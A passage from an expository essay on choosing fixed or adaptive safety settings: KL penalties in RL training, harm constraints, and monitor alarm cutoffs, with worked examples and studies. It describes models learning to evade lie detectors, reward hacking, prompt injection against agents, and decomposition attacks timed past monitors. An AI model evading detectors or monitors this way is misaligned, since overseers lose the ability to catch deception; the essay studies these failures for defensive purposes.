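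A setting can also come to depend on its surroundings. Ashby once joined two of the homeostat's magnets with a glass fibre, which made the machine unstable until it found new settings. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place. If a team chooses a cutoff while another filter is running, the cutoff could fail in the same way when someone removes that filter.

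In software, a team can run last year's cutoff in the background alongside the current one and compare which cases each would flag. Doctors cannot run this kind of test on a patient. The comparison would reveal drift in the cutoff but not in the scores, because both cutoffs are applied to the same scores.

### What the analogy can supply

Physiology can supply hypotheses about how a safety control might fail, and developers can check them:

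- A control may adapt to the problem it should correct, as the blood pressure reflex does in chronic hypertension. A team can check whether the data it uses to set a cutoff already contain undetected misuse.
- A convenient measurement may stop tracking what matters, as acidity does when carbon dioxide stays high. Comparing a monitor's scores with misuse that people found by other means would help to reveal this.
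- There may be no sensor for the harm at all. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who couldn't feel pain and whose mother, smelling burning flesh, found her leaning against a hot stove. If a monitor doesn't score some kind of misuse, no cutoff will catch it.

Physiology can't supply the value of any threshold. The limits on blood sugar depend on what human tissue can tolerate, and a monitor's suspicion score has no equivalent to that tolerance. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (2025) uses hormesis, in which a small dose helps and a large one harms, to limit how often an AI repeats an action. Hormesis is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be. For example, whether 100 paperclips are too many depends on the demand for paperclips.

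## Training experiments with fixed and adjusted KL penalties

The KL coefficient is the easiest of the three settings to study by experiment, because researchers can train the same model twice with different penalties and compare the results. They also have an exact formula for the model that training with a fixed coefficient should produce.

### Where a fixed coefficient leaves a model

Suppose the reference model gives answer y with probability a(y), and that answer earns a reward r(y). Training looks for new probabilities, q, that maximise

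J(q) = average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ a)

The solution, which Dymetman sets out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the reference model tilted towards high rewards. Multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p(y) = a(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Rewriting the objective in terms of p shows why this is the best possible result:

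J(q) = β × (ln Z − KL(q ‖ p))

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative. J is therefore largest when KL(q ‖ p) is zero, which happens only when q equals p.

If one answer scores a point more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so if the reference model has a bad habit that the reward doesn't penalise, the ideal solution keeps it.

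Much recent training on mathematics and programming uses a pass/fail reward, in which a program gives each answer 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The formula then becomes very simple, because training multiplies the odds of a valid answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1/ln 9, or about 0.455, the odds rise ninefold. A model that starts with 10% valid answers has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 1, or 50%. If the valid share goes from A to μ, the KL divergence is

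μ ln(μ/A) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − A))

The table applies these formulas to three starting points. The last column shows what would happen if a controller held KL at 0.15 nats, the target Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

| Valid answers before training | Valid answers after training with β = 0.455 | KL divergence with β = 0.455 (nats) | β needed to reach 90% | Valid answers with KL held at 0.15 |
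|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.228 | 30% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.455 | 77% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 0.07 | No training needed | Target out of reach |

The same coefficient moves the weakest model furthest from its reference and the strongest model hardly at all. To bring the two weaker models to 90% valid answers, a developer would have to use half as large a coefficient for the weakest model as for the other. Dymetman therefore suggests first choosing the share of valid answers, then measuring the reference model on a sample of questions and calculating the coefficient.

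Holding KL constant has a different problem, because it can make a model change more than it needs to. A model that starts with 90% valid answers could drop all its invalid answers, keep the valid ones in their old proportions, and still be only −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, from its reference. A controller with a target of 0.15 nats would keep lowering the penalty coefficient. With almost no penalty left, the model could drift from one valid answer to another, which would raise KL towards the target for no benefit.

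### When the penalty is weak

With no penalty, a model that gives many different valid answers and one that repeats a single valid answer both score 1 on a pass/fail reward. A small penalty should break the tie. As β approaches zero, the ideal solution approaches the reference model with its invalid answers removed, which keeps all the variety among the valid ones.

Real models often can't represent that ideal, and Dymetman built a tiny example to show what may happen instead. The model generates sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. But the trained model chooses each digit based only on the previous one, so it has no record of the first digit when it chooses the last. It can reliably produce a match only by repeating itself.

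When 1/β was 5, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. When 1/β was 10, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six valid sequences besides those three should have had about 49% between them, but got almost none. The KL-penalised objective favoured near-perfect validity over variety. The model's limits alone don't explain this, because other training objectives brought the same kind of model much closer to the ideal.

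This is one toy example, and Dymetman presents the general claim as a prediction rather than a theorem. It fits a pattern several groups have reported, in which pass/fail training improves a model's first attempt but reduces the range of problems it can solve in many attempts, sometimes to below what it was before training. If the reward were a pass/fail check for harmful content, the same pressure could favour one stock refusal, which would always pass.

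### Early rules for adjusting the penalty

Adjustable KL penalties began as a way to keep training stable. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to stop any single update from changing a simulated robot's behaviour too much. They noted that it is hard to find one value of β that works across different problems, or even throughout one problem.

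One solution was to measure the KL divergence after each update and adjust β for the next. The rule doubled β if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target, halved it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5, and left it unchanged in the band between those limits.

They compared this rule with fixed penalties and with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. Each method trained on seven robot tasks, three times per task. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result, the best version of each method scored as follows:

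| Method | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Clipping at 20% | 0.82 |
| Adjusted KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| No limit on updates | −0.39 |

Limiting policy updates had a very large effect on scores, but adjusting the KL penalty automatically made almost no difference compared with fixing it. The two kinds of penalty differed by 0.02 in average score over 21 runs, which is too little to favour either. Clipping also needed tuning, since it scored only 0.70 with the limit set at 30%. Clipping became the standard choice, and the doubling rule for adjusting the penalty remained mainly as a baseline.

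Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the adjustable penalty to language models. They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles, and measured its distance from the original model instead of from the previous update. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore used a controller:

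error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The coefficient can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates, whereas Schulman and colleagues' rule could double it in one. Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a proportional controller, but in the terms of the lake example it is an integral controller, because each correction builds on the last.

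A controller like this can hold a model at a chosen distance from the original, but it can't determine which distance is best. In one test, models that moved further from the original earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text. The penalty was partly meant to keep the model where the reward model's scores were still reliable. The researchers also tried to extend that range by collecting new human ratings during training and retraining the reward model on them. For one summarisation task, human raters preferred the resulting model 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on answers from the original. A developer who is worried about distance can therefore also retrain the reward model on ratings of the model's new outputs, although this costs more than changing a coefficient.

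OpenAI went back to a fixed KL coefficient for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained in 2022 to follow instructions, and chose the value by testing many. Human ratings were poor with no penalty or with a coefficient of 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

In the same sweep, OpenAI's researchers raised the coefficient to try to stop training from making the model worse at some standard language tests. Even at 2, a hundred times the default, the model still got worse at them, and the reward dropped considerably. Mixing some of the original training text back in worked much better. One likely reason the penalty failed is that it measures distance only on the prompts used in training, so a model can stay close to its reference on those prompts and still change elsewhere. If that's right, a small KL divergence on mathematics problems is weak evidence that a model still refuses to help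 make a poison.

### Putting the limit on harm

KL is at best an indirect measure of harm. Constrained training limits an estimate of harm directly. The developer sets a limit, d, on the average cost, C, where the cost is a score for harmful behaviour. Training then maximises reward − λ × cost, and a rule adjusts the multiplier λ after each update:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (C − d)

Suppose the cost is the share of harmful answers, the limit is 2%, and η is 10. At each update, λ rises by 0.3 if 5% of answers are harmful and falls by 0.1 if 1% are.

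In 2020, Adam Stooke and colleagues pointed out that this rule is integral control, so the constrained quantity can overshoot its limit and oscillate around it for a long time. They added proportional and derivative terms, which reduced both the oscillation and the total violation of the limit in simulated robot tasks.

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied an adjustable multiplier to language models. Human raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the researchers could train one model to score reward and another to score cost. After three rounds of training, harmful answers on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2%. The multiplier was not the only cause of this drop, because the researchers also collected new attack prompts between rounds. They also compared the multiplier with fixed weights on harm and found that it balanced helpfulness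 and harmlessness better. This is one of the few direct comparisons of fixed and adjusted settings that measured harm.

Three weaknesses follow from the method's rule. λ falls whenever harm is below the limit, so if harmful answers help the model earn reward, harm tends to settle at the limit rather than at zero. If the model can't meet the limit, λ grows indefinitely (windup). Because the limit applies to an average, very safe answers to most prompts can offset dangerous answers to a few. Peng and colleagues addressed this last problem in 2024 by penalising violations on individual prompts. None of these methods can limit a kind of harm that the cost model doesn't recognise.

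### Holding KL at 0.15

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used Stooke's controller in their work on lie detectors, to regulate KL instead of harm in models with up to 405 billion parameters. They chose a KL target of 0.15 nats because it overlapped with the distances in the earlier fixed-coefficient experiments, and to avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. They also noted that another group's large training run had ended at 0.075 nats.

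The aim of the experiment was to train honest models when careful supervision is scarce. The lie detector flagged answers that looked deceptive. A simulated expert rated the flagged answers and penalised lies. A simulated cheap rater handled the rest and preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. These ratings trained a reward model, which then trained the final model. A lie that got past the detector therefore received a higher reward than the truth, and the KL penalty was one of the few things discouraging such lies.

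Their controller has proportional, integral and derivative terms. If KL is 0.25, which is 0.1 above the target, the proportional term immediately adds 0.5 to the coefficient, while the integral term would need 500 updates at that KL to add as much. The derivative term acts only when KL is rising, and the researchers smoothed it heavily because KL estimates from single batches are noisy. They also stopped the coefficient from falling below 0.05. They report that KL stayed close to the target without oscillating.

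The peak coefficient of 7.76 comes from one of five runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different detector setting. In the other four, the coefficient never went above 0.47. The average in the run with the peak was only 0.23, so the peak must have been brief. Ziegler and colleagues' controller would have needed at least 255 updates to raise the coefficient from 0.05 to 7.76.

The exceptional run was also the one whose detector missed the most lies, about 41%. When a detector misses more lies, deception earns more reward, which creates a stronger push away from the reference model. The average coefficient was lowest, at 0.10, when the detector caught 98% of lies. This is only a hint, because there was one run at each setting, but it matches the lake example, in which heavier rain changed only how hard the pump worked.

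Hollinsworth and colleagues then repeated their main Llama runs with a fixed KL coefficient. KL varied with model size and was higher when the detector missed more lies, but the rates of undetected deception were very close to those from the runs in which a controller adjusted the coefficient. The controller made the comparison between model sizes cleaner, but it didn't make the models more honest or change the findings.

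That result is also a reason not to treat KL as a measure of safety, since models at very different distances from their references were about equally deceptive. Deception depended more on how many lies the detector caught. When it caught nearly all of them, the trained models were mostly honest, and larger models were more honest than smaller ones.

In a statistical analysis of the runs, the reference model's rate of undetected deception predicted the final model's rate about as well as the reward model's preference for lies did. The analysis can't prove cause and effect, but it agrees with the formula for the ideal solution, which implies that a penalty that keeps a model close to a deceptive reference helps to preserve the deception.

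The weakest part of the method was the detector's cutoff. Hollinsworth and colleagues set it to catch a chosen share of lies, which left the false-positive rate free to move. On familiar data, with the cutoff set to catch 90% of lies, the detector flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for every model above 1 billion parameters. Under distribution shift, the rate rose sharply:

- Detectors for the Qwen models that had trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at the same 90% setting.
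- A detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had trained on answers written by other models or by people. When it had to judge the model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at the strictest settings.

In the standard method, every false alarm goes to the expensive rater, which erases the savings that justified the detector. A cheaper version instead penalises every flagged answer, and it produced similar honesty even with a false-positive rate of up to about 50%. High false-positive rates therefore seem to be a bigger problem for the budget than for the trained model's honesty, at least in these experiments, where every comparison was between a truthful answer and a deceptive one.

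### Loosening the penalty when the model fails

Some newer methods set the coefficient from the model's performance rather than a KL target. *EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a base coefficient by a factor that rises with the share of correct answers in the current batch. The penalty loosens when the model gets most problems wrong, so that it can try new approaches, and tightens when it gets most of them right, to preserve what it has learned. Fixed limits on the factor keep the coefficient from vanishing or exploding.

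They compared EXPO with a standard method that uses a fixed coefficient, on six mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems. Allowed 32 attempts at each problem, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 63.3% of them when trained with the standard method and 76.7% with EXPO, a difference of four problems. The average gain over all six benchmarks was 2.66 percentage points. EXPO also trains the model more on questions it gets right about half the time, so these figures don't measure the effect of the adjustable penalty alone.

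The rule helps safety if a model finds a way to cheat the checking program, because the model's apparent accuracy rises and the penalty tightens, which slows further change in the model. But the rule also loosens the penalty when a model keeps failing, whatever the reason. This is worrying if the problems are impossible or the checker is broken, because that is when a person ought to be looking at the training run.

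### Distance per update and distance from the start

The early robot experiments limited how far a model moved in a single update, while Ziegler and colleagues limited how far it ended up from the original. A model that stays within the first limit can still end up far from the original after many updates.

Clipping at 20% is a limit of the first kind. An action that starts with a probability of 10% can reach 89% after twelve updates that each raise it by a fifth. KL divergence can grow faster than the sum of its values for each update. The simulated robots chose their movements from bell curves, and if a curve's width stays the same, KL grows with the square of the distance its center moves. Ten updates of 0.01 nats in the same direction therefore produce a KL of 1 nat from the starting curve, rather than their sum of 0.1.

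A penalty on distance from a reference model prevents this only if the reference stays fixed, and some recent recipes change it during training. DeepSeek's R1 training replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. ProRL, Nvidia's 2025 recipe for unusually long training runs, also resets the reference from time to time, because the KL term can otherwise dominate training and nearly stop progress.

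The pass/fail example shows the effect of replacing the reference model. A model that initially gives 10% valid answers is trained with β = 0.455 until it reaches the ideal solution. The trained model becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

| Round | Valid answers | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.37 | 1.76 |
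| 3 | 98.8% | 0.07 | 2.21 |

As with the lake's drifting target, the usual KL reading falls in every round while the distance from the original more than quadruples. This happens because, under the general formula, each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again, so n rounds have the same effect as one round with a coefficient of β/n. After ten rounds, a developer whose settings still list a coefficient of 0.455 has in effect trained with 0.0455.

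In this example the movement is harmless because the reward is exactly what the developer wants. With an imperfect reward model, repeatedly replacing the reference would remove the limit on how far the trained model can exploit the reward model's flaws. Replacement can be reasonable when the original model is weak and the checking program is reliable. Even then, a team can keep a frozen copy of the original and record the trained model's distance from it without penalising that distance. It could also require each new reference to pass the same safety tests as the first.

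*Pixelis* continuously updates the reference for its KL penalty. In the final phase, the model keeps learning from unlabelled questions after its main training, and the KL corridor of 0.10 to 0.20 is measured from a moving average of the model. At each update, the average moves 1% of the way towards the current model, so if the model changes at a steady pace, the average trails it by about 99 updates. The corridor therefore limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can move in total over the experiment's 8,000 updates.

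The KL control seems to have worked as a limit on speed. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%, and the median KL was about 0.16. When the researcher removed the control, KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. But the experiment compared a controlled penalty with no penalty, so it can't show whether a well-chosen fixed coefficient would have worked just as well. The model was also learning from its own majority votes, so if most of its attempts agreed on a wrong answer, slowing its movement would delay the damage without preventing it.

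### Training without a KL penalty

Several recent recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty on distance from a reference model. The best known is DAPO (2025), which still limits individual updates through a form of clipping. Supporters argue that the penalty keeps a model from moving far enough from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. They also have less reason to worry about a bad reward model, because a program checks the answers. Lin and colleagues reply that removing the penalty gives up stability for exploration.

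That argument is mostly about accuracy. EXPO's six benchmarks test mathematics, and *Pixelis* measures how well a model answers questions about images and videos. Neither test would reveal that a model had become more willing to help with a cyberattack. A reliable checker for mathematics answers also doesn't protect other behaviour.

The most direct recent evidence that the strength of the KL penalty affects safety comes from models trained against a lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their detector only to decide who rated each answer. Putting the detector's score into the reward is riskier, because the model can then earn reward by learning to fool the detector. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), cited by Hollinsworth and colleagues, found that models did learn to evade such detectors, but that either a strong enough KL penalty or a heavily enough weighted penalty for being caught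 prevented this.

That is a good reason to keep a KL penalty when the reward includes a detector's score. It is weaker evidence for keeping one in ordinary mathematics training, where the model has no detector to evade. To learn what dropping the penalty does there, researchers would need to train matched models with and without it and compare their responses to the same harmful requests.

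## Measurements of monitor cutoffs

Researchers can compare monitor cutoffs without training anything. They score a set of cases once and then try every cutoff on the same scores.

A team usually chooses a cutoff for real use by scoring cases it believes are harmless and setting the cutoff so that the share of scores above it matches the team's alarm budget. If reviewers can open 1% of harmless cases, the cutoff is set so that 1% of these scores are above it. This method doesn't use harmful cases, so, as Pramod and colleagues point out, the false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common misuse is.

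Setting a cutoff from a small sample requires more caution. With 100 harmless cases and a 5% false-alarm budget, simple counting would allow five false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows four, to keep the rate under 5% on average over possible samples. Gao wants 95% confidence that the true rate is under 5%, which allows only one.

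Gao's method needs at least 59 harmless cases to set a cutoff for a 5% budget. If a team has only 58 and puts the cutoff at the highest score among them, there is a 5.1% chance (0.95⁵⁸) that none of the 58 came from the top 5% of harmless scores, which would make the cutoff too low. A 1% budget requires at least 299 cases. These minimums assume that new cases resemble the sample.

### A million cases a day

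Suppose a service handles a million harmless cases a day. Their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful cases follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation but a mean of 3. A cutoff of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless cases and catches 75% of the harmful ones.

The table shows two changes. In one, the scores of harmless cases rise by 0.27, perhaps because users have taken up a topic that looks slightly suspicious. In the other, 1% of the million cases become harmful. Before that change, harmful cases are too rare to affect the alarm count.

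| Situation | Cutoff | Alarms a day | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2.33 | 10,000 | 75% |
| Harmless scores rise, cutoff fixed | 2.33 | 20,000 | 75% |
| Harmless scores rise, cutoff moved to restore 1% | 2.60 | 10,000 | 66% |
| 1% of cases become harmful, cutoff fixed | 2.33 | 17,400 | 75% |
| 1% of cases become harmful, total alarms held at 10,000 | 2.67 | 10,000 | 63% |

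When scores for harmless cases rise, the team has to choose between twice as many false alarms and a lower catch rate. Either choice could be reasonable, and the team can at least see both drawbacks.

In the last row, the alarm count looks normal on a day with 10,000 harmful cases. The monitor misses about 3,700 of them, compared with 2,500 under the fixed cutoff. If 5% of cases became harmful, there would be 50,000 harmful cases and only 10,000 alarms, so the monitor could catch at most 20% of the harmful cases.

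Still, the fixed cutoff doesn't increase the number of cases reviewers can open. If they can open only 10,000 and pick them at random from the 17,400 alarms, they will find about 43% of the harmful cases. They would find 63% by opening the 10,000 highest-scoring cases. A team can keep the cutoff fixed, so that the number of alarms can rise, and have reviewers start with the highest scores. The reviewers would find the same 63%, and the team would also know that 7,400 alarms had not been reviewed.

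The change would also show in reviewers' findings, since almost every alarm used to be false and 63% are real in the last row of the table. A team that records only the number of alarms loses this information.

Pramod and colleagues treat a limit on flagged harmless cases as practically the same as a limit on all flagged cases, because misuse is rare in deployment. In the example, 1% misuse is already too common for the two limits to be equivalent, since the fixed cutoff flags 9,900 harmless cases but 17,400 cases in total.

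### Good rankings and poor alarms

Papers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The monitor in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.98 and still misses a quarter of harmful cases at a 1% budget. AUROC averages over all cutoffs, including many that would flag far more cases than anyone could review.

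Gao measured this gap for monitors that read a language model's internal activations. One monitor, which also used the text of the request, identified high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% and 74% of them at cutoffs set for 5% and 10% false alarms. Another monitor predicted whether a model would refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.935, and caught 72% and 78% at cutoffs set for the same false-alarm rates. Both fell short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand for a usable alarm, which was to catch at least 80% at both rates.

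Part of the shortfall comes from setting cutoffs cautiously. The high-stakes monitor had only 69 harmless cases for calibration, so its 5% cutoff had to be the highest score among them, and the monitor flagged just 0.7% of new harmless cases. More calibration data would have allowed a lower cutoff. In a test on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases and set no cutoff, so the monitor could never raise an alarm and therefore had no false alarms.

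One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an agent would obey a hidden malicious instruction it had just read in a tool's output. At the 5% cutoff, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, and at the 10% cutoff it caught four. The AUROC compared single attempts, but each case contained up to ten attempts at the same task. One harmless attempt with a high score was enough for a false alarm, so the cutoff had to be higher than the AUROC would suggest.

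Gao also tried training the refusal monitor to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% instead of 78% and had fewer false alarms. The monitor with the best AUROC can therefore perform worse at a given budget. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% budget made the monitor much worse.

Better scores seem to matter more than more elaborate methods for deciding when to raise an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues compared a single calibrated cutoff with more complex statistical monitors that combine evidence over time. The single cutoff did about as well and raised its alarms earlier. Changing the source of the scores made a much bigger difference. On mathematics problems, with false alarms near 30%, scores from a separate checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while scores from the solving model's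 own confidence caught about half.

### The lowest reachable false-positive rate

Sometimes no cutoff can meet the budget. If 63% of harmless cases get the maximum score, then any cutoff that flags anything flags at least 63% of harmless cases.

Pramod and colleagues found this problem in two monitors they tested on prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in an email or web page is meant to take over an agent. The lowest false-positive rates the monitors could reach were 63% and 86%, above the 10% limit. Both scored how malicious the conversation's content was, and they often gave top scores to harmless cases, in which the malicious instruction was present but the agent had refused it.

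A different prompt solved the problem. It gave the first monitor the same conversation but asked it to score the agent's latest action. With this prompt, the monitor caught 99.7% of the harmful cases within the 10% budget. Adjusting the cutoff, whether by hand or with an automatic rule, would not have uncovered this fix.

A catch rate also doesn't measure timing. Pramod and colleagues also tested decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. The improved monitor flagged 94% of these within the budget. But even at the best cutoff for timing, its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the job in only 43% of cases. Most badly timed alarms came too early. Some of those may still be useful to a reviewer, since early alarms often pointed to preparation for the harm. Only one of the 21 early alarms that the researchers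 examined came before any harmful content had appeared.

### Alarm budgets in practice

When a service runs several detectors at once, their false alarms add up. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) studied AI agents that make payments, using detectors from their employer, Gordon AI. When they set each of seven detectors to flag 10% of legitimate activity, the detectors together sent 47% of it to review. Seven independent detectors would have sent 52% (1 − 0.9⁷), so the false alarms overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. The paper mentions the 47% in a single sentence and doesn't break it down by detector.

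Their solution was to combine the detectors' outputs into one score and set one cutoff for a 10% budget. It makes sense to apply the reviewers' budget to everything they receive. In three separately generated sets of simulated traffic, the cutoff flagged 6.5%, 7.6% and 7.2% of legitimate sessions.

Allowing more false alarms doesn't always catch more fraud. The combined detectors caught 26% of fraud at a 1% false-alarm budget, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. At the 10% budget, detection was no better than chance for eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. One of these was overcharging by a genuine seller, which is hard to detect because honest prices also vary and overlap with inflated ones.

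Review can also cost more than the harm it prevents. The median payment was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assumed a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. On their test traffic, the system would have cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. It would break even at a median payment of about five cents. For smaller payments, they suggest that a person review an agent once enough evidence against it has built up, instead of reviewing each payment. This changes what counts as a case, as does grouping an agent's steps into tasks.

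These dollar figures can't be applied to a monitor for dangerous misuse, where the harm from one missed case could far outweigh the expense of a review. But they show why a standard 1% or 5% budget isn't inherently right, since the right budget depends on what a review costs and how much damage a miss does.

### A fixed cutoff when conditions change

Gao's cutoffs for 10% false alarms gave nearly 20% on new cases, probably not just by chance. One of them flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases. Gao calculates that if the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been under 0.2%. False alarm rates also differed widely between tasks. At the cutoff for 5% false alarms, a monitor that read only the visible text flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

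Scores can shift even if users behave as before. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets while varying quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory, and temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Changing these settings shifted the scores, so results from a matched setup substantially overstated how reliable the cutoffs would be. An engineer who switches to a quantized version of a model could therefore invalidate a cutoff without changing the monitor or noticing any change in traffic.

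Hospitals saw a much larger shift early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many American hospitals used a program from the company Epic that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff when the score reaches a cutoff. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after COVID-19 reached 24 hospitals. Patient numbers fell by 35% as hospitals postponed planned operations, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its alerts in April 2020.

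Some of those extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker on average and severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis. A rule that held the number of alerts constant would have spared staff the extra alerts, but it would have raised the cutoff as the wards filled with higher-risk patients. The cutoff had also performed poorly before the pandemic. In a separate evaluation of earlier records at Michigan, the program alerted on 18% of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

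A team can set a separate alarm for shifts in traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an alarm that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores and goes off when the two distributions differ too much. It detected 87% of the shifts tested without a false alarm on matching traffic that hadn't shifted. With windows of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 cases after the shift.

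Those shifts were easy to detect because the traffic went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In the worked example, when 1% of cases become harmful, the share of scores below any given value changes by less than one percentage point. A window of 100 scores is far too small to detect that change, but a comparison of whole days, with a million scores in each, could detect it.

The shift alarm has its own cutoff, which can fail in the same way. Leong found that false alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed production traffic unless he recalibrated the alarm on representative traffic.

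### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of waiting for someone to notice a shift, a system can correct its cutoff after every case. The best-known method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for prediction sets. A prediction set is a list or range of possible answers that should include the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Their version adjusts the error level from which the system works out its cutoff. A later version, which *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) sets out, moves the cutoff directly:

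new cutoff = old cutoff + step × (observed error − target error)

For a monitor, let the observed error be 1 when a harmless case sets off an alarm and 0 when it doesn't. With a target of 1% and a step of 0.1, each false alarm raises the cutoff by 0.099, and each harmless case that passes lowers it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one harmless case in 100 sets off an alarm. To control missed harm instead, the team would reverse the sign of the update, because fewer harmful cases are missed when the cutoff is lower.

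The long-run error rate has to approach the target, and the proof is short. Add up the changes over T cases. All the cutoffs in between cancel, which leaves

last cutoff − first cutoff = step × (number of errors − T × target error)

Dividing both sides by step × T gives

error rate − target error = (last cutoff − first cutoff) / (step × T)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 10. If the cutoff rises above 10, no case can set off an alarm, so the cutoff can only fall. If the cutoff drops below 0, every case sets off an alarm, so the cutoff can only rise. It therefore never gets more than one step outside the range. The numerator of the fraction stays at about 10 or less while the denominator keeps growing. With a step of 0.1, the error rate must be within about one percentage point of the target after 10,000 harmless cases, and within about 0.01 percentage points after a million.

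*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the full proof. In the terms of the lake example, the rule is an integral controller because the cutoff is a running total of past errors. Åström and Murray's result for integral control applies only if the system comes to rest, but this proof doesn't require that. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) states that the scores only have to be bounded, so the traffic can change in any way.

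This strong result applies only to the average over the whole run. A monitor that flagged no harmless cases for 99 days and all of them on the hundredth would also average 1%. The step size affects how high the error rate can get in a single period. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes a trade-off between oscillation and long periods of excess error, as with the lake's pump.

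Gibbs and Candès tested an adaptive method with a small step size, 0.005, on predictions of how much share prices would swing. The predicted ranges were meant to include the actual value 90% of the time. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed setting fell well below 90%, while the adaptive one stayed close to it. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

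The rule also doesn't account for severity. If a team uses it to hold the share of harmful cases a monitor misses at 10%, a missed piece of spam counts the same as missed help with a weapon, so the monitor could meet its target while missing every serious case.

The biggest obstacle for AI monitoring is that the rule needs the correct label for each case. A share price forecast can be checked the next day. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that the method can handle any shift "as long as feedback is provided", but Leong points out that true labels typically don't arrive in real time for safety classifiers. Reviewers can identify false alarms, but they don't see the harmful cases that raised no alarm.

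Counting every alarm as an error would remove the need for labels, but the proof would guarantee only a steady alarm count, as in the last row of the table. Also, if a system relearns its cutoff from traffic, the people who supply that traffic can move the cutoff.

### Tests on language models

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested this kind of rule on a language model's answers to ten-option multiple-choice questions. The target was to leave the right answer out of the prediction set 10% of the time. After the questions shifted towards philosophy, a fixed cutoff left it out 48.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the adaptive cutoff.

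The adaptive cutoff kept its error rate steady by producing very long lists, which contained 8.9 of the ten options on average. A monitor could similarly hold missed harm steady by flagging nearly everything. The steady error rate also gave almost no sign of the shift, whereas the paper's separate alarm, which tests whether a fixed cutoff still works, did go off. A team that adapts its cutoff therefore still needs to track how far the cutoff has moved.

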